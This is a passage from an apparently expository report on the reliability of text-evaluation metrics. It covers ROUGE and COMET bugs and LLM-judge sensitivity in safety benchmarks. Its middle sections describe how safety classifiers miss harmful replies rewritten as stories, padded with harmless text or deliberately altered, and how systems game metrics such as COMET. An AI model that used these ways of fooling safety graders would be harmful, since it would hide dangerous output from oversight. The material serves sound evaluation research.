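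The comparison counts how many individual scores differ from the original software's but doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a package that gets most scores wrong could still produce a nearly correct average. Whether the scores match can also depend on the settings. Google's package computed ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correctly without stemming, but 14% of its ROUGE-1 scores were wrong when stemming was on. Its default version of ROUGE-L was wrong for 97% of summaries, while the package's alternative version was right for all of them without stemming.

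The error with the widest reach is probably the one in MS/rouge, a package developed at Microsoft. Instead of F1 it computes F1.2, which gives recall more weight than precision. With P for precision, R for recall and β for the weight, the general formula is

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

F1 sets β to 1, and F1.2 sets it to 1.2. A summary with a precision of 35% and a recall of 51% has an F1 of 41.5% and an F1.2 of 43.0%. On the Lead-3 summaries, raising β from 1 to 1.2 added 1.33 points to ROUGE-1. The package's revision history indicates that its programmers confused two settings of the original software, one of which belonged to a different version of ROUGE and had a default value of 1.2.

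According to Grusky, almost every image captioning paper that reports ROUGE now contains this error. Captioning scores may still be roughly comparable with one another because they share the error, but they are not comparable with correctly computed scores from other fields. Even within captioning, the error favours systems with high recall, which tend to write longer captions.

Grusky then showed that a faulty package can make a weak system appear to beat the best one. With the original software, Lead-3 had a ROUGE-1 of 40.34, and BRIO, the best published model, had 47.78. With a popular package called AJ/pyrouge, Lead-3 scored 73.89. Grusky presented this as a new model, "Rogue-3", and explained the score in an appendix. The package has a bug that treats every character as a word, which inflates scores because any two English texts share many letters. Grusky used the package's default configuration,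 so the bug, not an unusual choice of settings, caused the increase.

Disclosing the scoring program and its parameters might not have exposed the trick, because AJ/pyrouge splits text incorrectly before passing it to the original ROUGE program. An author could truthfully write that the scores came from the original program and list the correct parameters.

### Metrics that are themselves models

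COMET's developers took a multilingual language model and trained it further to predict the scores that human raters had given to translations, mostly at WMT conferences. The standard version takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and returns a score normally between 0 and 1. Another version works without a reference. COMET's scores agree with human ratings much better than BLEU's do, so switching to it makes scores more valid, but they still depend on the scoring set-up.

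Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored one system's translations with the same COMET model under two versions of the COMET software. From version 1.1.2 to version 2.2.2, the English-to-German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while the English-to-Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Users can install the old version by accident, because the usual upgrade command installs 1.1.2 on computers with the outdated Python 3.7.

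They also varied numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number in the model, which engineers often lower to save memory and time. Going from 32 bits to 16 made no meaningful difference. Going to 8 bits raised the English-to-German score from 0.822 to 0.852 but made the metric much less accurate. COMET put 88.5% of pairs of systems in the same order as human raters at 32 bits, but only 38.5% at 8 bits, which is below the 50% expected by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about 8-bit scoring, but COMET does not offer it by default, so the result is not evidence that published scores are affected. It does show that a higher average score doesn't mean a model-based grader is working properly.

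When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the official English-to-German references with heavily paraphrased ones, COMET scores dropped sharply. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old order and the new. A comparison between systems can therefore remain sound despite a large shift in scores, provided the same set-up scores every system. Comparing scores from different set-ups can mislead.

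A trained metric's scores also depend on the ratings it learned from. When the researchers retrained COMET without the worst-rated quarter of the English-to-German examples, its average score for the same English-to-German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. They also trained a version on translations labelled with the year of the conference, since human marks had been higher in 2021 than in 2019. This version gave the test set an average score of 0.749 when every translation was labelled "2021" and 0.737 when every translation was labelled "2019". Real users don't add such labels, but a model could learn to associate high marks with a subject or style in the same way.

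Zouhar and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied the text instead, using bad translations to find errors that COMET doesn't penalize enough. An empty translation scores zero on BLEU, but files of empty lines averaged between 0.316 and 0.392 on the standard COMET model, depending on the languages. In rare cases, an empty line scored higher than the real translation of the same sentence. Correct translations into the wrong language scored much higher than empty lines. When the task was to translate into Russian, Ukrainian translations scored 0.797, close to the 0.853 for Russian ones and well above the 0.463 for unrelated Russian sentences. Human raters had probably scored few such outputs, so COMET had little chance to learn that they should score zero.

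COMET is a family of models that can score the same text differently, yet at least 12% of the 417 papers that the researchers checked did not identify the model used. Their program sacreCOMET prints the model, software version and precision so that authors can publish them with a score.

Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, examined another group of model-based metrics, which use BERT, an earlier language model, to compare texts by meaning. Most of these metrics need no training on human ratings. The researchers tried to reproduce published claims about four of them and found serious problems with three. For MoverScore, they reproduced five of seven results exactly. The other two were lower, and MoverScore's developers explained privately that they had prepared the text differently for the languages in those two results, which neither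 their paper nor their code revealed.

Chen and colleagues then varied MoverScore's settings and measured how well its scores agreed with human ratings. This tests whether the settings change the metric's quality, whereas Post's and Grusky's tests show only how much the scores change. Across four options for removing common words, the standard deviation of agreement was usually 2–4% of the average, but it was more than 10% for Russian in the 2017 data. Turning off a weighting that gives rare words more influence usually changed agreement by less than 5%, but in one case, German to English in the 2019 data, agreement fell by more than 35%.

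Such effects can be larger than the improvements that researchers claim for new metrics. MoverScore and BaryScore match words between two texts by more elaborate methods than the older BERTScore, and the papers introducing them reported better agreement with human judgments. When Chen and colleagues ran all three on the same BERT model, the three metrics performed similarly. Part of BaryScore's apparent advantage arose because the BaryScore paper reported correlations for MoverScore about 0.05 lower than those Chen and colleagues obtained.

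### COMET as a precedent for LLM judges

Of these metrics, COMET is the most similar to an LLM judge. Both compute scores with a neural network, so unlike in the gloss example above, nobody can work through the calculation by hand. A reader has to know which model produced the score and how it was run. Both can also give a fairly good score to an output that a person would immediately reject, and both have preferences learned in training.

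Developers can also exploit COMET's weaknesses, even unintentionally. Zouhar and colleagues describe earlier work in which a translation system trained to raise its COMET score learned to produce "universal translations" that received high COMET scores whatever the source sentence was. At the 2024 WMT conference, a system that used an automatic metric to choose among candidate translations came first on all the automatic metrics but did less well with human raters. Jailbreak searches guided by a judge could likewise exploit the judge's weaknesses.

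The comparison is limited because COMET's developers trained it on human marks for the task it performs, while a general-purpose judge learns its task largely from a prompt. A judge's set-up also includes the prompt, the temperature and the code that extracts the verdict, none of which COMET has. Researchers can download and keep a particular COMET model so that others can repeat the scoring years later, but they can't do this with a judge that runs only on a company's servers. For these reasons, the COMET results probably understate how much can vary in a judge's set-up, though they don't measure how much that variation affects a judge's scores.

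### Three different faults

The experiments involve three faults that call for different remedies: undisclosed settings, defective software and metrics that measure the wrong thing.

A score may be correct even when its settings are undisclosed. All the German-to-English scores that Post computed for online-B are valid BLEU scores, and a reader who knew the settings could avoid comparing scores computed with different ones. Publishing the settings solves this problem if authors then use the same settings or rescore the outputs.

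Defective software produces a score that does not follow from the stated formula, so naming the package helps only if somebody has tested it. Grusky ran the original program and its replacements on the same texts, which is a suitable test and requires no human ratings. COMET has no independent formula to check against, so a difference between two software versions is not enough to determine which one is right.

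A metric can also measure the wrong thing even when the software works correctly and every setting is public. Marie and colleagues scored all the 2020 Japanese-to-English systems with the same version of SacreBLEU and the same settings. NiuTrans beat Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant difference, but human raters put Tohoku-AIP-NTT first. If the raters were right, the error came from what BLEU counts, so disclosing every setting would not have changed the BLEU ranking.

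Rescoring experiments address undisclosed settings and defective software. They can show that a metric measures the wrong thing only if researchers add human ratings, as in the tests of 8-bit COMET and of MoverScore. Post explicitly did not consider whether BLEU reflects quality.

Comparisons with human ratings can also contain software errors. SentSim, one of the four metrics that Chen and colleagues examined, had appeared to outperform simpler methods at predicting human judgements of translations. However, the original evaluation code read the wrong column of the data file, so it compared SentSim's scores with the translation model's confidence in its own output instead of the human ratings in the next column. With the right column, one version's correlation for English-to-German translation fell from 48.4 to 6.2 on a scale of 100, and its average across languages dropped below those of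 the simpler methods.

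## Experiments that change the judge or the style of an answer

An LLM judge has more settings than BLEU or ROUGE, including the model, the prompt and the rating scale, and changing any of these may change the scores. Researchers test for this by giving the same saved answers to different judges. A judge may also react to features of an answer that are unrelated to its substance, such as layout or tone. To test for that, researchers rewrite the answers without changing their content.

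### Rewording the judge's prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the judge's prompt and kept the judge model, the definition of harm and the replies the same. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies under 12 prompts. Half of the prompts told the judge to check each claim in a reply separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, worded differently but meant to be equivalent.

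| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |

The wording of the prompts mattered more than the deliberate differences between them. Asking for an overall verdict gave an average harmful rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for checking each claim, and leaving out the expert role raised the average from 11.4% to 12.9%. Versions meant to be equivalent differed by up to 10.8 points on average across the six models. The third version was usually the strictest, although it contained no extra requirements.

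DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 grading prompts, so anyone who used a single prompt for every model would have ranked it most harmful. But a reader who found DeepSeek's 13.3% in one paper and Claude Sonnet's 21.9% in another that used a different prompt would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek was safer. When two models have closer rates, their order can depend on which prompt is used to grade them both. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). When Zhang redrew the set of requests at random 1,000 times, the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the draws.

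Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. These requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. In the other categories the rate varied by at most 5.4 points. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, which is large relative to that category's average harmful rate of 5.5%.

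Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which prompt is best. Each range is also the gap between the two most extreme of 12 prompts, and two prompts chosen at random would usually differ by less. A second experiment used three judge models but gave each different prompts. GLM-5 reported the most harm as a judge, 14.2% on average, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. However, GLM-5 received all the third versions of the prompts, which had also made Claude Sonnet stricter, so the difference could be due to the model, the prompts or both.

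### Comparing prompts, scales and models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, avoided this problem by testing every combination. They used ten judge models, most of them released in 2026, on two kinds of task. In the first, the judges rated 501 sentences for how positive they were and 521 for how toxic they were. Each model used three prompts of increasing detail and four rating scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), making 120 set-ups in total. The researchers converted all ratings to the 1–7 scale and compared them with the average ratings of human volunteers.

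In the second task, the judges saw a very hard exam question, the correct answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The researchers varied the judge model, the prompt and how much the judge reasoned before deciding, for a total of 60 set-ups and 600 questions.

The table shows the effect of changing one choice while keeping the others fixed. For the ratings, it gives the average change in a judge's mean bias, in points on the 1–7 scale, with the largest change in brackets. The last column gives the average share of right-or-wrong verdicts that changed.

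| Choice changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) | not applicable |
| Detail of the prompt | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) | 2.5% |
| Judge model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) | 4.1% |
| Amount of reasoning | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2.0% |

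Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model matters most. That is true for sentiment and for the exam answers, but for toxicity the rating scale had a larger effect until they excluded the scale from −3 to 3. They suspect that judges read its zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the equivalent of 1 on the 1–7 scale, so a judge that gives it 0 overrates it by 3 points. If that happened with one sentence in ten, the average rating would rise by 0.3 points, which is close to the actual average overrating of 0.31 on this scale. Detailed prompts that explained each point on the scale reduced the problem.

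Most of these effects are small. The average set-up was 0.11 points away from the human average, and most judges came closer to that average than two popular toxicity classifiers did. Toxicity ratings depended more on the set-up than sentiment ratings did, and the human volunteers also agreed less about toxicity. This is a reason for caution about safety tests, where people often disagree about what counts as harm.

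On the exam answers, all 60 set-ups were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but they made different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect on scores is much smaller than this gap, because the judges made few errors. In 3,600 verdicts, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted about 208 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones, so it would overstate the tested model's accuracy by 5.6 points. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 65 wrong answers and rejected 93 right ones, which would understate it by 0.8 points. The two judges would thus score the same answers 6.4 points apart. Longer prompts cut average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, but by the same arithmetic this changes the score by only about two points.

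The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed about an answer. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as a correct verdict. The researchers decided the correct verdicts for the other 47 answers by hand. Switching to another judge model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on those 47 answers on average.

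The experiment cannot show whether these choices change the ranking of tested systems, because one model wrote all the exam answers and another wrote all the sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead rank the judges by their agreement with the human ratings, and that ranking changed with the prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 was the best toxicity judge in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth of ten in two others. A judge that did best in someone else's test may therefore do badly with a different prompt. Averaging the ratings of three judges based on different models reduced the distance from the human ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

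### Judges that reverse a ranking

Other studies did grade competing systems with more than one judge, and some of their rankings reversed. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku appeared safer. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed the order.

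Changing the judge raised one model's score by 40 points and lowered the other's by 4, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores agree. One possible cause is that a judge grades some models' replies less accurately than others'. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

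Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case from Mei and colleagues, who graded a jailbreak called PAP-top5 in two ways. Keyword matching, which searches for fixed phrases, gave an attack success rate of 0 on every model. Mei and colleagues' own judge gave rates as high as 0.43, even on GPT models. In the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues studied, however, keyword matching counted far too many successes. Keyword matching can therefore either understate or overstate harm.

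These reversals involve old models and crude judges, but newer judges also disagree. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training a model to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation. To check that their results did not depend on one judge, they had six judges grade 3,738 conversations with one of their models. For each pair of judges, they calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes/no verdicts that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when their verdicts are unrelated. The correlations were all positive, but the judges were "only moderately correlated" and disagreed about a substantial fraction of the conversations.

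The paper's scores show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that each judge rated safe, with and without X-Boundary, an existing defence that alters a model's internal representations. AdvBench and CoSafe are sets of test conversations.

| Judge | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, with X-Boundary | CoSafe, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.5% | 97.9% | 84.9% |
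| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 97.7% | 69.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 85.0% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.8% | 95.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.6% | 80.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 65.3% | 36.8% | 90.1% |

The first four judges scored the model as safer on AdvBench with X-Boundary, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored it as less safe. With 516 conversations, gaps of 11 and 28 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The undefended model's safety scores on CoSafe also vary by judge, from 42.4% to 97.4%.

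Among the eleven versions of Llama that Ma and colleagues compared on AdvBench, X-Boundary came second with GPT-5 mini as the judge and last with Qwen3Guard. This contradicts their claim that switching judges moves all the methods up or down together and leaves the ranking essentially unchanged, although their own trained models did stay at or near the top whichever judge graded them. The judges are also less independent than they suggest, because the HarmBench classifier, which they describe as held out from training, supplied the reward for one of the two trained models.

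### Rewriting the answer in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, kept the graders fixed and changed the style of the replies. They took 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and used a language model to write three versions of each, one as a bulleted list, one in the tone of a news report and one as a story. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels gave the rewritten replies the same labels in at least 99% of cases. Any large change in a grader's verdicts must therefore come from the style.

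The researchers tested four safety classifiers and reported how often each one missed harmful replies and flagged harmless ones. From those error rates, one can calculate the share of replies that each classifier flagged as harmful, which should be 50% in every column.

| Classifier | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
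| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

Rewriting replies as stories with the same content lowered the measured harmful rate by 16 points with the HarmBench classifier and raised it by 4 with Llama Guard 3. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% as stories. A model that tends to answer with stories could therefore look safer than one that writes plainly, even if both give the same harmful help. Lists and news reports had smaller effects, and lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

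The sample contained only 50 harmful replies, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point increase in misses amounts to 12 replies. All four classifiers are also small by current standards and date from 2024.

Eiras and colleagues also altered replies to mislead the classifiers, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original replies, but two of the three alterations made it miss every harmful one. The HarmBench classifier was less accurate on the original replies but held up best against the alterations. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary replies may therefore still fail on replies designed to fool it.

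Such failures may occur because graders rely on features that usually accompany safe replies. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety whatever follows it. Two other possible cues are citations, which are common in safe replies about misinformation, and offers to help with something else, which often end refusals. They inserted the same apology, or the same offer, into many different replies to see whether it affected the verdict. Unlike a rewrite by a language model, this method leaves the rest of the reply unchanged.

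### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that can run many of these checks. It takes a benchmark and a judge and generates altered versions of the answers. Some alterations should leave the mark unchanged: extra blank lines, extra spaces, indentation, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content. Others should change it, such as a rewrite that turns a harmless reply into a harmful one. The tool also submits exact copies of an answer to check whether the judge gives each copy the same mark. Dev and colleagues released it in February 2026 through RAND, an American research organisation.

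The experiment used four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on two safety benchmarks (HarmBench and FORTRESS) and a set of student essays marked from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected mark, averaged across all four.

| Version of the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 68% | 83% | 38% |
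| Changed blank lines | 62% | 73% | 35% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 55% | 83% | 53% |
| Indented lines | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Meaning reversed | 63% | 50% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting generally disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does, with FORTRESS as the exception. If so, a comparison of two models could partly reflect how they format their answers. The scores for exact copies weaken this conclusion. The tool counts matches with an expected mark, so a judge that was wrong about the original answer will usually fail the formatting test too. On the essays, the judges did about as well on reformatted answers as on exact copies, which suggests that they had trouble marking essays in general. The HarmBench results support the conclusion better, since scores for all three formatting changes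 were 6 to 18 points lower than for exact copies.

None of the four judges did best on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most even results across the HarmBench tests and the least even on the essays, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 per point of accuracy, so a more expensive judge is not necessarily more reliable. But the researchers started from only ten items per benchmark, so a few different verdicts could change these averages considerably. The results are better treated as a demonstration of the tool than as a ranking of the judges, and newer models have since replaced all four.

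### Length, order and self-preference

The effect of length is hard to test because longer answers often contain more substance, so the RAND tool tries to add words without adding substance. Longer versions did better than exact copies on HarmBench (77% against 68%) and worse on FORTRESS (65% against 83%), so these small samples show no consistent effect. Indirect evidence comes from the HarmBench paper, which found that measured attack success rates fell as the tested models wrote longer replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since extra text at the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. When Eiras and colleagues lengthened harmful replies with harmless material, the HarmBench classifier missed more of them, and its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% with the longest additions.

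Order matters only when a judge compares answers side by side, so it doesn't affect most safety graders, which assess one reply at a time. Suppose two systems are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If system A always comes first, it will appear to win by 60 to 40. Alternating the order brings the expected result back to 50–50, although many individual verdicts will still be wrong. Researchers measure the problem by swapping the two answers and counting how often the judge's choice changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes this check and a test for length in an audit of eight judges (four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive versions of MiniMax-M2), which can show whether a larger or newer model from the same family is a more reliable judge.

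Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour answers that the same model wrote. It is hard to measure because a model's answers may really be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing judges. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. The quality of the answers, their order and the medical specialty did not explain the effect, and neither did telling the judges which model had written each answer.

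A shift of 1.22 positions is large compared with the gaps between some of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average ranks of 4.30, 4.39 and 4.62, so any of the three could rank above the other two if it were the only judge. A panel of all eight models reduces the problem, because each model's vote for itself counts for only an eighth of its average and every model gets such a vote. Some of the problem remains because some judges favoured themselves more than others.

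This evidence comes from current models, but it concerns rankings of medical answers, and a safety judge that gives a yes/no verdict on a single reply might behave differently. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own replies. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, Gemini 3.7 Flash was very lenient towards answers from another Gemini model. Neither study set out to measure self-preference, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff could not have separated it from general leniency, because one Gemini model wrote all the exam answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has published code and data for studying the bias.

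### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that ignored every change would pass all the style tests, so judges also need to be tested on changes that should alter their verdict. When the RAND tool rewrote replies to reverse the correct verdict, the four judges gave the new correct verdict in 63% of cases on HarmBench and only 50% on FORTRESS. Some rewrites may have been unconvincing because a small model, GPT-4o mini, produced them, although human reviewers accepted them without edits.

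Dev and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 records of AI agents carrying out tasks in several steps. They edited each record once to introduce a violation of the benchmark's rules and once to remove any violation. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 clean records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Both judges were 81% accurate overall, but Claude's errors would make agents look safer than they are, while Gemini's would make them look more dangerous.

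Judges can also fail to respond when the reply stays the same but the standard changes. A pharmacist's assistant and a children's tutor need different rules about drugs, and the company building either one will want the judge to apply its rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including general models and specialised safety graders, new background information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe.

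Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that the effects of a judge's prompt are less predictable than they appear. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can move the harmful rate by 20 points, while changing the definition of harm may have little effect. The two studies used different judges and tests, so nobody has yet shown both faults in the same set-up. Even so, printing the definition of harm in a paper does not show that the judge applied it.

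### Are judge settings worse than metric settings?

Point changes alone don't show whether judges are less stable than the older metrics, because a point means something different on each scale. Rewording a judge's prompt moved a harmful rate by as much as 24 points, while preparing the text differently moved BLEU by 0.5 to 1.8 points in Post's experiment, and stemming moved ROUGE-1 by 1.7 points in Grusky's. A harmful rate is a share of replies, so a ten-point rise on HarmBench means that the judge considers 40 more replies harmful. A BLEU point does not correspond to any number of good or bad translations. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study uses ratings from 1 to 7, so one point is a sixth of the range.

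A fairer comparison measures each effect against the usual gap between competing systems. Stemming raised scores by more than three times the average gap between leading summarisers. In Zhang's data, each model's highest and lowest harmful rates differed by an average of 13.4 points, just under three times the average gap of about 5 points between neighbouring models in the ranking. By this measure the two problems are about equally serious. The comparison is rough because Grusky changed one setting, while Zhang took the extremes of 12 prompts and chose models with very different levels of safety. Models of similar quality would be closer together, so the same change in wording would matter more.

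A change in BLEU's settings usually moves competing systems' scores in the same direction, though not by the same amount. Judges seem to be worse in this respect, because changing the judge can raise one system's score and lower another's, as it did for the two Claude models and for Llama with and without X-Boundary. Using one judge for every system therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

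How far these findings apply today depends partly on the age of the judges. The effects of prompt wording, judge model and self-preference appear in models released in 2026. The evidence on storytelling and deliberately altered replies comes from small classifiers released in 2024, and the RAND results come from general models of 2024 and 2025. Newer judges may be less easily misled by style, but many published safety scores still come from the older classifiers. For example, Ma and colleagues used both Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier in 2026.

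## Agreement with human raters on general text quality

Researchers compare graders with human raters to find out which of several conflicting scores is right. Translation researchers do this every year at the WMT conference, and they have found that the result depends on the statistic used, the systems tested and who does the rating.

### How WMT tests a metric

Each year, teams enter translation systems at WMT, and human raters mark a sample of the output. Other teams enter automated graders, which score the same translations without seeing the human marks. The organisers then rank the graders by how well they reproduce those marks. Because the translations are new, a grader cannot do well by having seen their marks in training.

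*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) covers 48 graders, 16 language pairs and about 20 translation systems per pair. For 14 of the pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the translation from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), a method called error span annotation (ESA). For the other two, which used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters also categorized each error, and a formula generally deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

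Human ratings also decide the official ranking of the translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier ranking based on metrics, but warned that it might favour systems that use a metric to choose among several candidate translations.

### Ranking systems and ranking texts

Researchers compare graders with people at two levels. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test set and check whether the grader and the human raters rank the systems in the same order. This agreement is all a buyer needs to choose between two systems. At the segment level, researchers check whether the grader and the raters rank translations of individual passages in the same order, which is the agreement a publisher needs if it wants software to catch bad translations.

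Several statistics can measure either kind of agreement. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line, and runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs, either of systems or of translations of one passage, in which the grader prefers the one that people preferred. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order.

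A grader can do well at one level and badly at the other. The table gives an invented example, with the number of points by which system A leads system B on five passages.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Passage 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | +5 | +10 | +5 | +20 | +10 | +10 |
| Metric X | −10 | −10 | −10 | +40 | +40 | +10 |
| Metric Y | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | −70 | −6 |

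Metric X gets the average exactly right but scores the worse translation higher on three of the five passages. Metric Y scores the better translation higher on four passages, but one large error makes it rank the wrong system higher overall.

Plain pairwise accuracy treats a small difference between two systems the same as a large one, so WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level since 2024. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value, which is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if they are about equal. The same test is run on the grader's scores, and the grader's accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. For example, if the human scores clearly favor the first system (0.02) and the grader's scores barely separate the two (0.40), the accuracy is 0.62. On the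 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that the soft version gave almost the same scores as the plain one but sorted the graders into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10.

### Outliers, raters and tuned systems

One very bad system can make a poor metric correlate almost perfectly with human ratings. Suppose people give four good systems scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 61, 63, 60 and 62. Pearson's correlation is zero. If we add a fifth system that gets 40 from people and 30 from the metric, the correlation rises to 0.995, although the metric still ranks the four good systems no better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rises less, from 50% to 70%. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn drew attention to the effect of outliers in 2020, and WMT now relies on statistics based on rankings.

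In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used three reference-free metrics to score about 80,000 candidate translations. The metrics' scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.87, but mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. The researchers also compared the metrics with human scores from 2025, using only each passage's highest-rated translation. The correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Using only top-rated translations unavoidably lowers these correlations somewhat, since the human scores averaged 94 out of 100 and left little variation to predict. Still, published comparisons often involve the best systems, which are the hardest to separate with these metrics.

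Results also depend on who the raters are. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations from the 2020 conference. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. A metric that reproduced the crowd's ranking well would have agreed less with the professionals' ranking.

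A metric can also lose accuracy when developers tune translation systems to score well on it. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned this way, the system-level accuracy of COMET-22, a widely used version of COMET, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, hardly changed (0.849 to 0.840). LLM judges could lose this advantage if developers begin to train translation systems to score well with them.

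### LLM judges at WMT

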